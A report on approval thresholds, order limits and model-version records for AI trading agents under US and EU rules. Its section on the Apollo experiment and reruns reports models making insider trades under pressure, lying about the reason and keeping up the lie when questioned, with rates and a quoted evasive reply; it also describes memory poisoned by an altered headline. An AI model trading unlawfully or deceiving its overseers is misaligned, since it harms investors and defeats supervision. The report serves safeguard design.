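# Human Approval Thresholds and Model-Version Records for Autonomous AI Trading

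## Autonomous AI trading and the two proposed safeguards

A trading agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses trades in shares or other securities and can place the orders itself. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software tools for reading news, looking up prices and placing orders. The agent can place a mistaken or unlawful order before anyone notices, and its owner may later struggle to explain the order. Two safeguards address these problems. One is an approval threshold, an order size above which a trade waits for a person's approval. The other is an archive of every version of the model, which a firm keeps so it can explain a past trade if someone sues.

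Professional traders still use AI fairly cautiously. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, found in discussions with practitioners that AI is mostly used in small modules of larger trading systems, such as one that informs a price forecast, and that people still supervise those systems. Retail customers can already give AI more autonomy. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers choose to have their AI agents trade without prior approval, as lawyers at Husch Blackwell explain on LexBlog. Agents have also traded in public contests. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 set eight leading AI systems against each other in four competitions (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Across contests of this kind, most systems lost money, and they made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

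### How an agent differs from a fixed-rule algorithm

Conventional trading algorithms, which long predate language models, follow "if-then" rules that people wrote, such as "if the share price falls by 3%, buy 100 shares." A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts these rules with AI systems that learn patterns from large and varied datasets, including social media and satellite images, and then trade without direct human intervention.

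*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, identifies three assumptions behind the existing supervision of algorithms, all of which language-model agents break. The first is that somebody wrote down the logic of a decision, so others can inspect it. An agent instead produces a free-text rationale, which can misstate why it acted. The second is that the system's state is just the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day. An agent also carries memory between sessions, and false information stored there can shape later orders without tripping any risk control. The third is that a tested version will do the same thing on the same inputs until the firm makes a controlled change. An agent may decide differently on identical inputs. If it relies on a hosted model, which a vendor runs and the firm reaches over the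 internet, the vendor can also update the model while the firm's own software stays the same.

The source code and the day's market data provide most of what is needed to explain a fixed-rule algorithm's trade, but an agent's owner needs much more to explain one of its trades. Here, a model version means one exact state of everything that shapes the agent's decisions: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the prompt (its written instructions), the tools, the settings and the surrounding code. Changing any of these creates a new version, even if the vendor's name for the model stays the same.

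### The path of one order

A fictional trade in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, described by Ren and colleagues, shows where each safeguard acts. On Day 1, the agent's news feed delivers a headline that someone has altered to read "NVDA upgraded", and the agent saves to its memory a belief that Nvidia has good prospects. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. By Day 9 the position has lost money, and the firm opens a review.

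Suppose the share in the Day 5 order costs $200. The model reads its stored belief and current prices and produces an instruction to buy 1,000 shares. Software around the model turns the instruction into an order with a notional value, or dollar size, of $200,000. For shares, notional value is price times quantity.

An order passes through the firm's own checks before it leaves the firm. A hard limit rejects an order, and nobody at the trading desk can override it. A soft limit triggers a warning or a pause, which an authorised person can override. An approval threshold works like a soft limit that always pauses the order. If the firm sets the threshold at $150,000, the Day 5 order waits until someone approves it, while an order for 700 shares, worth $140,000, goes through without human review. If the firm also has a hard limit of $1 million per order, an order for 6,000 shares, worth $1.2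 million, is rejected even if the approver would have accepted it.

The order then goes to a broker, which runs its own checks and sends it to an exchange. The exchange matches it with sellers, and the broker passes a report of the fill (the price and quantity traded) back to the firm and the agent. After the fill, the firm generally cannot undo the purchase and can only sell the shares at whatever price the market offers. Approval therefore has to come before the order leaves the firm.

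For each order, the firm archives a decision record that covers the whole path, with the stored inputs, the model version, the output, the approvals and the fill. Some of this has to come from sources that the agent cannot alter. In the fictional trade, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares but the agent's own account shows 3,000, so a reviewer who relied on the agent alone would start from the wrong position. People outside the firm may also need the record. If an investor sues in the United States, the case goes through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence on request.

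### The Apollo insider-trading experiment

An unlawful purchase is worse than a mistaken one, which is a commercial problem. Much of the concern about unlawful trades by AI goes back to an experiment on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, published the experiment that year as *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. It concerned material non-public information (MNPI), which is information that would matter to investors, that the public does not have, and that insiders may not trade on.

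*Artificial Insider*, Manabat's 2026 legal note in the *American Criminal Law Review Online*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio for a financial institution. GPT-4 could look up stocks, execute trades and message colleagues. The researchers then put it under pressure. Its manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results, its own search for low- and medium-risk trades failed, and another employee forecast a general market downturn. An employee then passed on a tip about an event such as a coming merger, with a warning that trading on it was not permitted.

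GPT-4 sometimes made the trade anyway. It then reported the trade to the manager without giving the real reason, and sometimes stuck to the false account when questioned directly. In its private reasoning, it usually recognised that the trade was unethical and illegal, weighed the risks and justified going ahead. As Manabat points out, the behaviour was inconsistent, even though the researchers had built the scenario to provoke it. The likelihood of the insider trade also changed substantially when the researchers varied the written instructions from profit-seeking to strongly discouraging.

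GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but researchers have rerun the scenario on later models. The largest rerun, *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families. It compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported on it. Each agent or team saw a public recommendation to hold the stock and private news of a merger. No prompt included instructions to use the private news or hide anything. The researchers ran every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure 100 times per model.

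| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip, share of all runs | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misreported the reason, share of those trades | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the false account when questioned, share of those reports | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All of the above, share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Working in a team made the unlawful trade about twice as likely. It barely changed how often agents lied about the trade afterward, because single agents that traded on the tip already lied nine times in ten. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, one Llama model replied, "My algorithms identified strong upward potential in Linear Group". A supervisor who saw only that reply would find nothing wrong with the trade.

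Instructions that stressed compliance did not solve the problem either. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams with these instructions still ended in sustained deception in 80% of runs. Additional honesty training helped much more. Across all conditions, it cut sustained deception by teams from 62% of runs to 15%. These figures come from a simulation with a fixed script, and another AI model did the scoring, so they do not predict how often a deployed agent would break the law.

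Insider trading was less frequent with other prompts. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was tested on 149 insider-trading prompts based on the Apollo scenario. Most responses were counted as refusals and a smaller share executed trades, although "refusal" included every response that neither made a trade nor found one. The trading rate evidently depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the scenario.

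*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the more basic objection that the Apollo prompt supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and GPT-4 continued the story. On this view, the experiment shows that a model can produce a coherent series of deceitful actions but leaves open whether it had any aim of its own to deceive. GPT-4 also chose its words partly at random in the original test, as chatbots normally do, so a lie in the transcript may not be the answer the model ranked highest.

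The objection is fair as a point about motives, but it matters less to a firm, which has to deal with the trade and the false report whatever caused them. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm. Shkolnikov's experiments on two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, are also directly useful for designing an approval step. The models read that an agent had traded on a merger tip, then had to answer whether the agent had received non-public information. When the manager did not already know the source of the trade, the preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and under negative wording it shrank to 8 points and 1 point, respectively.

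A person who approves trades is in the position of that uninformed manager. If the approver sees only the order and the agent's stated reason, the approval depends on that reason, which is the part of the record these experiments give most cause to doubt. The approver therefore also needs to see the agent's inputs. All of the reruns used open-weight models, so they don't show how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would behave in the same situation.

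### Who proposes the safeguards

Manabat proposes that each firm adopt a written policy. Its central requirement is that a person approve every action an AI system selects, not only those above a size threshold. A firm could enforce this by denying the system access to live trading platforms and communication tools. That would prevent the system from sending orders that no one has reviewed, but it would also limit the system to advising on trades.

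The policy would add regular audits, more frequent than a firm's ordinary IT audits, in which a specialist checks the system for harmful new behaviour and its outputs for deception. Manabat also suggests a "scratchpad" on which the system reasons in view of its users. The Apollo experiment gives this some support, since GPT-4's private reasoning often revealed the insider trade. Manabat concedes that asking an agent to show its work will not always expose misconduct, and that outside the laboratory the overseer will not know which stock the tip concerned. The proposal is a precaution, as the note reports no known real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system.

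Manabat's policy contains neither a size threshold nor an archive of model versions. Size limits are an older idea. FINRA's *Key Challenges*, part of a 2020 report by the self-regulatory body for US brokers, records that some firms exploring machine learning for trading had built in "amount or threshold limits for trade orders". It describes limits on the system and does not mention a person approving larger orders. An approval threshold combines such a limit with the human approval in Manabat's policy. This compromise is weak against insider trading in particular, because an order based on a stolen tip can be small. Size indicates how much a trade can cost the firm, but very little about whether the trade is lawful.

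Ren and colleagues make the clearest case for keeping model-version records. They list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer of trading agents needs, including the model version and configuration, human approvals and overrides, and a replay, in which the firm runs the agent again on the same inputs. None of the studies they survey records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

Two other law review articles address broader questions in the same debate. Colesanti (2025), in *Accountable AI and Insider Trading*, discusses accountability for AI under insider trading law. Manabat relies on this article for the history of that law and for the cases on traders who hacked companies for information. Gonzalez (2025), in *A New Blue Sky*, asks whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, can effectively regulate AI that harms investors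 through malice, recklessness or accident.

Both safeguards are also relevant to a problem lawyers have raised about assigning blame. Most securities fraud cases require proof of scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, which is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent behind a trade, according to the LexBlog article. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) suggests that the SEC might look instead at the people and procedures around the model, including how the firm approved its data sources and whether a person reviewed the model's output. An approval would then be part of the evidence, and the firm would need the archive to show what the approver saw.

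The two safeguards still serve very different purposes. In the fictional Nvidia trade, an approver on Day 5 could have looked for the headline in the original news feed, failed to find it and refused the order. The archive could not have stopped either purchase, but on Day 9 it would let a reviewer trace both to the altered headline and run the Day 5 decision again without it. By then the firm would already hold the shares at a loss.

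## What current rules require on trade limits, supervision and records

The United States and the European Union (EU) both require hard limits on orders, and the EU also requires firms to log changes to their trading software. These duties fall on brokers and investment firms and apply whether a trader or an AI agent chose the trade. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a person to approve an agent's trades above a certain size or requires a firm to keep a copy of each model version.

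### Order limits in the United States

The main US rule on order limits is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a venue outside the exchanges that also matches buyers and sellers), and to brokers that give customers this access. A hedge fund or private customer that runs a trading agent has no duties under the rule, but the broker that carries its orders to the exchange does.

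*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that fall outside appropriate price or size limits, applied order by order or over a short period. Suppose the firm in the fictional Nvidia trade has a credit threshold of $5 million with its broker and a size limit of $1 million per order. If it has already used $4.9 million of its credit, the broker must reject the $200,000 order on Day 5, even though the order is well within the size limit. The rule contains no dollar amounts, so the broker chooses these figures.

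Other checks concern legal compliance rather than the broker's exposure. The broker must block orders in securities that the customer is restricted from trading, and must limit access to people and accounts it has authorised. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. A restricted list could stop an insider trade like the one in the Apollo experiment, but only if someone had already put the company's shares on it. The rule also does not expressly require the broker to find out what software a customer uses, so the broker may not know which model is trading in an authorised account, or that the model has changed.

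The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may delegate specific legal checks to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, but it can't delegate the financial limits. An approval threshold that a fund builds into its own agent therefore doesn't help meet the broker's duty, however strict it is. The broker also can't replace the required limits with a pause that an approver can lift, because the rule requires it to reject orders that exceed those limits. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

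The rule covers securities, including share options, but not futures or cryptocurrencies that are not securities. The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, once proposed a rule on preserving trading source code but later dropped it. The gap for cryptocurrencies already matters, since Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) describes agentic trading as available for them as well as for stocks and options.

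### Supervision by FINRA

Brokers that belong to FINRA must also follow its Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must review the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. The firm may concentrate on the riskier trades. Of all existing US duties, this one comes closest to human approval of trades, but the review can take place after the trade.

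*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules are "technologically neutral" and apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool. It warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and reason through so many steps that a firm struggles to trace the outcome. It says firms "may wish to consider" where to place a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Monitoring of generative AI "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs and "tracking which model version was used and when". Ignoring these suggestions would not by itself break a rule.

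A broker has the same legal duty to supervise an AI agent as any other trading tool, though it may need to do much more to meet that duty. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes agents as subject to existing expectations, which call for supervision suited to how each agent works. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further, arguing that a firm's supervision and record-keeping obligations "shift materially" once an AI system can take action. The wording of FINRA's report fits Debevoise's reading better.

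FINRA went further in its next report, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The practices FINRA suggests for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

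Taken literally, that last suggestion rules out trading agents altogether, much like Manabat's proposal to keep AI systems off live trading platforms, but it is only a suggestion. In an earlier post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA listed "trade execution agents" among the types of agent, noted that they operate with varying levels of human oversight, and asked firms for feedback to inform future guidance. A broker that gives an agent access to trading is therefore not in breach, but it should expect an examiner to ask why it departed from the suggested practice.

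FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists a notice on a rule that requires employees to register if they design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. The rule predates language-model agents, but an employee who rewrites an agent's prompt to change how it trades is arguably modifying a strategy, even without touching any code.

### Order limits and human approval in the EU

The EU rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and to firms that let clients send orders to a trading venue under the firm's own trading code (direct electronic access). RTS 6 supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, and neither text mentions AI.

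ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, sets out how it thinks national authorities should apply the law in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In its view, a firm engages in algorithmic trading whenever a computer algorithm determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. If an agent proposes buying 1,000 Nvidia shares and a person clicks "approve", the algorithm has still chosen the quantity, so RTS 6 applies. An agent that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the trader decides the terms and no algorithm executes the order. An EU firm therefore can't avoid RTS 6 by setting an approval threshold, even if the threshold is zero and a person approves every trade.

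RTS 6 requires human approval mainly for the algorithm itself. A person designated by senior management must authorise any algorithm that leads to order execution before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades and venues it uses, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on its positions.

Once the algorithm is live, the firm must check every order before it reaches a venue. The checks include a maximum value, a maximum volume and a permitted price range. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must also disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A person therefore has to intervene even when each order is too small to reach an approval threshold.

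ESMA calls hard limits "hard blocks" and treats them as mandatory. A trader must not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. Splitting a blocked order into smaller ones must not bypass the limit. For example, if the maximum order value is $150,000 and an agent divides a $200,000 purchase into four orders of $50,000, each would pass on its own. ESMA therefore expects the firm to apply the limit to the original order as well as the smaller ones, and to check the running total.

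Soft limits, or "soft blocks", are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA suggests that a trader should have to take an active step to override one, such as re-entering the order details. An approval threshold for an agent could meet that recommendation, provided it is below the hard limit and the agent cannot clear the warning itself.

RTS 6 also has a procedure for orders that the firm's controls have blocked but the firm still wants to send. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. The procedure can be used only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. It is the part of RTS 6 that most resembles human approval of a single large order. But a firm couldn't use it as its everyday approval step, because circumstances are no longer exceptional if an agent's ordinary trades regularly hit the hard limit.

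RTS 6 requires firms to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they use. Firms must therefore know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

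Providers of direct electronic access must run their own checks on clients' orders, separate from any the clients run, and only the provider may set the limits. If the client is not an authorised investment firm, ESMA holds the provider solely responsible for the client's compliance. As under the US market access rule, a client's own approval threshold can add to the provider's controls but cannot replace them.

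After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national authorities examined firms' use of pre-trade controls in a 2024 exercise. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that implementation was often inconsistent and "not always robust". ESMA responded with the briefing, which is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA (2026) says it may update the briefing as technology develops.

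### Records of trades and records of models

SEC Rule 17a-3 requires US brokers to keep a memorandum of each order showing its terms, the account, when the broker received and entered the order, and the price at which it traded. The memorandum must also identify the employee responsible for the account, if there is one, and either identify whoever entered or accepted the order for the customer or note that the customer entered it electronically. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep the memorandum for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and sets six years for some other records, such as ledgers. A lawsuit can extend these periods, because courts expect the parties to preserve relevant evidence.

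Brokers that store these records electronically must either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate the original after any change. A separate rule, 204-2, requires investment advisers to keep a memorandum of each order for five years. The memorandum must identify the person at the adviser who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order, which is awkward to apply if an AI agent did both.

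The broker's memorandum of the Day 5 purchase would show an order for 1,000 Nvidia shares, the account, the times and the price. It could settle a dispute about what the agent bought, but it would not contain the altered headline, the belief in the agent's memory or the model version. Rule 17a-4 also covers communications relating to the broker's business, which could include some of an agent's messages to staff or customers, but neither rule mentions a model's weights, prompt or memory. The market access rule also requires the broker to keep its supervisory procedures, its annual reviews and a written description of its risk controls. These documents would help show what limits were in force on Day 5, but not how the agent reached its decision.

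The EU requires more records about the software. Under Article 5(7) of RTS 6, a firm must record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine learning component, changing a risk threshold and replacing an outside provider or data feed. A new prompt also appears to fit the definition because it can alter an agent's behaviour, though ESMA does not mention prompts. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

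This duty is hard to meet with a hosted model. If the vendor updates the model without telling the firm, the firm can't record when the change happened or who approved it. RTS 6 still holds the firm fully responsible for software it buys or outsources. ESMA expects contracts to give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the power to suspend trading without the vendor's consent. A firm that uses a vendor's standard terms may have none of these rights, so it should make sure it has them before it lets the agent trade.

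A perfect change log could show that an employee replaced the agent's prompt on 3 March with a manager's approval, but RTS 6 does not expressly require firms to keep the old prompt or the old model in working order. EU firms also keep records of their orders for five years, and the two sets of records together could establish which documented configuration was live when an order was sent. The firm could run that configuration again only if it had chosen to keep it.

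### AI and model rules that mostly leave trading out

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act would suit trading agents well, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. That category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. ESMA's briefing confirms that it currently excludes algorithmic trading, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation they already hold under financial services law. An agent that interacts directly with people may still fall under the Act's transparency duties, but these require telling people they are dealing with AI and would not produce a record of trades.

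The rules for US banks have a similar gap. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk management, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing rapidly. This makes some sense, as detailed expectations could soon be out of date, but it leaves banks without specific guidance on the models that are hardest to validate. Other laws still apply, so a bank's brokerage subsidiary that gives an agent access to an exchange must comply with the market access rule.

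India controls changes to algorithms more tightly. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors. It requires brokers to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and algorithmic orders must carry an identifier so that the exchange can trace them. If users cannot see an algorithm's logic (a "black box"), its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again when its logic changes. A language-model agent would probably count as a black box. The circular does not require a person to approve individual trades. In June 2025, SEBI consulted separately on guidelines for AI in securities markets, covering senior management oversight, testing and documentation.

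In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk at all financial institutions. The proposed guidelines cover human oversight and AI agents. They describe sound practice in general terms and do not set an order size above which a person must approve a trade.

### The dispute over new rules

The SEC proposed a rule on this kind of technology in July 2023 but withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, and said that it did not intend to issue final rules. The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest that arise when they use predictive technology with investors, such as an app that steers customers towards trades that earn the firm more money. Firms would also have had to record when they first used a covered technology and each date they materially modified it,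 which is a basic version record. The rule would not have limited order sizes or required a person to approve trades.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has since urged caution in regulating new technology, warning in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that the agency can suffocate innovation with costs and uncertainty when it is too slow, too rigid or too ready to treat novelty as suspect. The argument for leaving the rules alone is strongest for order limits, because the market access rule already requires a broker to reject an oversized order. Rewriting it for each new kind of trading software would add little.

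A group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sees other regulatory gaps. On 23 June 2026, they sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They pointed out that retail platforms let customers connect outside AI agents while disclaiming any responsibility to control, supervise, monitor or audit them. AI developers have operated largely outside securities regulation. The lawmakers worried that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades simultaneously and amplify market stress. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal.

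In their fifth question, the lawmakers asked whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as order-size limits, trade approval procedures or transaction logs. Current rules already require brokers with market access to limit order sizes and keep order records, but not to offer a way to approve trades. The lawmakers also asked whether a broker's obligations change when a customer chooses to use a third-party agent. The text of the market access rule clearly indicates that obligations under that rule don't change, because it covers customers' orders regardless of how customers choose them. It is much less clear what a broker must do to supervise a model that it did not choose and cannot inspect.

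Some of the lawmakers' other questions have no ready answer in the rules. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability a developer bears when its agent trades for a retail investor. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, as in the Nvidia example, and whether Congress needs to pass new legislation.

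The lawmakers requested written answers by 31 July. On 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai reported that it could find no public response from the SEC to the letter, though the agency had commented on agentic finance in general. In July, LexBlog described the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as building frameworks for governing AI. In October, the SEC published its examination priorities for the coming year. Examiners will look at "super intelligence threats" as well as fee conflicts and complex products, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). These priorities do not create new duties for firms.

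### What is mandatory and what is voluntary

The rules in the table apply to US brokers and to EU investment firms that trade by algorithm. A private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is not subject to them.

| Part of the safeguards | US brokers | EU investment firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on orders | Mandatory for brokers with market access (Rule 15c3-5) | Mandatory (RTS 6) |
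| Soft limits that warn or pause | Voluntary | Voluntary, but ESMA strongly recommends them |
| Human approval of trades above a set size | Voluntary; FINRA suggests considering where to place a human in the loop | Voluntary, except when a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked |
| Human approval of a new or substantially updated algorithm | Voluntary; FINRA suggests formal review of AI tools | Mandatory (RTS 6) |
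| Means of stopping the agent | Clear shutdown authority is a FINRA suggestion | Mandatory ability to cancel all unexecuted orders (RTS 6) |
| Records of orders and trades | Mandatory (Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | Mandatory |
| Log of material software changes | No general requirement | Mandatory (RTS 6) |
| Prompt and output logs | Voluntary; FINRA suggests them | No express requirement for trading agents |
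| Record of the model version behind each trade | Voluntary; FINRA suggests tracking versions | The firm must identify the algorithm behind each order, but not expressly its version |
| Working copy of each past model version | No express requirement | No express requirement |

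## Setting the size above which a person must approve

Neither US nor EU rules set an approval threshold, so a firm that wants one must choose its own. It can express the threshold in dollars, in shares, as a percentage of the stock's usual trading volume, as a percentage of the portfolio, or as a possible loss. An order can be small by one of these measures and very large by another.

### What to measure

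A share count is the simplest unit for the threshold but also the most misleading, because it ignores price. A threshold of 10,000 shares would treat a $30,000 order for 10,000 shares at $3 each the same as a $6 million order for 10,000 shares at $600 each.

Between late 2012 and mid-2014, Merrill Lynch limited order sizes partly by share count, and erroneous orders that passed its limits disrupted the market at least 15 times. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a 5-million-share limit on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, which allowed an order about 63 times the normal daily volume. Merrill set other limits as high as 25 million shares and cut them to 50,000 after the SEC started investigating. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, most orders from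 one Merrill unit also had a $250 million limit. When combined with a 5-million-share limit, the dollar limit mattered only for shares priced above $50. An order for almost $15 million of a $3 stock would have reached neither limit.

Notional value puts cheap and expensive shares on the same scale, and a firm can add it up across different stocks, but it depends on a reliable price. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a price feed was down at the time. The field the trader checked multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus 1 and showed minus 58 million, which looked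 right. A separate warning about the basket's total value showed only that the system could not find the figure. An approval system should therefore pause any order that it cannot price.

Dollars also say little about how easily the market can absorb an order. For that, a firm can compare the order with the stock's average daily volume, the number of shares that change hands on a typical day. Price impact follows a well-established pattern called the square-root law:

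price move ≈ c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on almost eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 samples, the exponent averaged 0.489, close to the 0.5 of a square root, and c averaged 0.842. With that value of c and a daily volatility of 2%, a $200,000 order would move the price by about 0.05% in a stock that trades $200 million a day, and by about 0.53% in one that trades $2 million a day.

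The law describes large orders that traders execute gradually. An agent that sends the whole order at once could move the price much further. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.01% of a day's volume is typically available at the best price, even in the most liquid Tokyo stocks. An order for 1% of daily volume is about 100 times the amount available at that price.

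An order's size as a percentage of the portfolio shows how much it matters to the portfolio's owner. A $200,000 order is 0.2% of a $100 million fund but 40% of a $500,000 private account. A percentage threshold is therefore useful for private customers, but a large fund could sharply move the price of a small stock with an order far below its threshold. The firm should take the portfolio's value from its broker, not from the agent.

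Approval thresholds for trades that use options or borrowed money need to be based on possible loss, because the price of the trade can be far below the amount at risk. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells call options on 10,000 shares that now cost $200 each, with a fixed price of $210, and receives $2 per share. The order brings in only $20,000, but if the shares rise to $240, the firm loses $30 per share on the options, for a net loss of $280,000. Similarly, a customer who adds $400,000 of borrowed money to $100,000 of savings loses half the savings if the shares fall by 10%.

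One common adjustment uses the option's delta, which is how much its price changes when the share price changes by $1. If the delta is 0.3, the options on 10,000 shares initially behave like 3,000 shares, worth $600,000. Delta rises as the share price rises, so this adjustment understates the loss from a big jump. A safer method is to recalculate the value of the whole position for several large price moves, such as 10% and 20% in each direction, and compare the largest loss with the threshold.

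For ordinary shares, it makes sense to pause any order that exceeds either a dollar threshold or a percentage of daily volume. Pausing orders that reduce risk leaves a firm exposed for longer, but exempting them would have let through the mistake by Citigroup's trader, who was placing a hedge (a trade meant to offset an existing risk).

### Coverage and workload

A lower threshold puts more money under review, but it also gives the reviewers more orders. How fast the workload grows depends on the mix of order sizes. A common assumption is that sizes follow a power law, which means that most orders are small and a few very large ones account for much of the money. If a firm sends N orders a day, the smallest order is m, the threshold is T and the exponent of the power law is α, then:

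orders to review = N × (m ÷ T)^α

share of dollar value reviewed = (m ÷ T)^(α − 1)

The second formula works only if α is greater than 1. The table uses illustrative figures of 20,000 orders a day, a minimum order of $1,000 and an exponent of 1.5. The average order is then $3,000, and the agent trades about $60 million a day.

| Threshold | Orders to review per day | Share of dollar value reviewed |
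|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| $4,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| $10,000 | 632 | 32% |
| $25,000 | 160 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 20 | 10% |

With this exponent, the number of reviews rises with the cube of the coverage, so covering twice as much money takes eight times as many reviews. A $10,000 threshold means one decision every 37 seconds during the six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. At three minutes per decision, that would keep about five people busy all day. The 20 reviews at a $100,000 threshold would take one person an hour.

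A firm can also start with the number of reviews its staff can handle, B, and work backwards:

T = m × (N ÷ B)^(1 ÷ α)

If the staff can handle 100 reviews a day, the threshold comes out at about $34,200 and covers 17% of the dollar value.

The share of money a threshold covers can differ from the share of mistakes it catches. Citigroup's error made the trade more than 7,000 times larger than intended, so even a very high threshold would have caught it. But if an agent adds one zero to a $3,000 order, the $30,000 order stays below a $100,000 threshold. A firm can catch such errors by also comparing each order with the agent's usual order size in that stock.

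### How well the example fits real trades

The exponent of 1.5 comes from market data. In *Statistical Properties of Share Volume Traded in Financial Markets*, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues studied trades in the 1,000 largest US stocks in 1994 and 1995 and found an average exponent of 1.53. For four actively traded stocks, the exponent ranged from 1.47 to 1.87. If the example used 1.87, a $10,000 threshold would produce 270 reviews a day instead of 632, but those reviews would cover 13% of the money instead of 32%.

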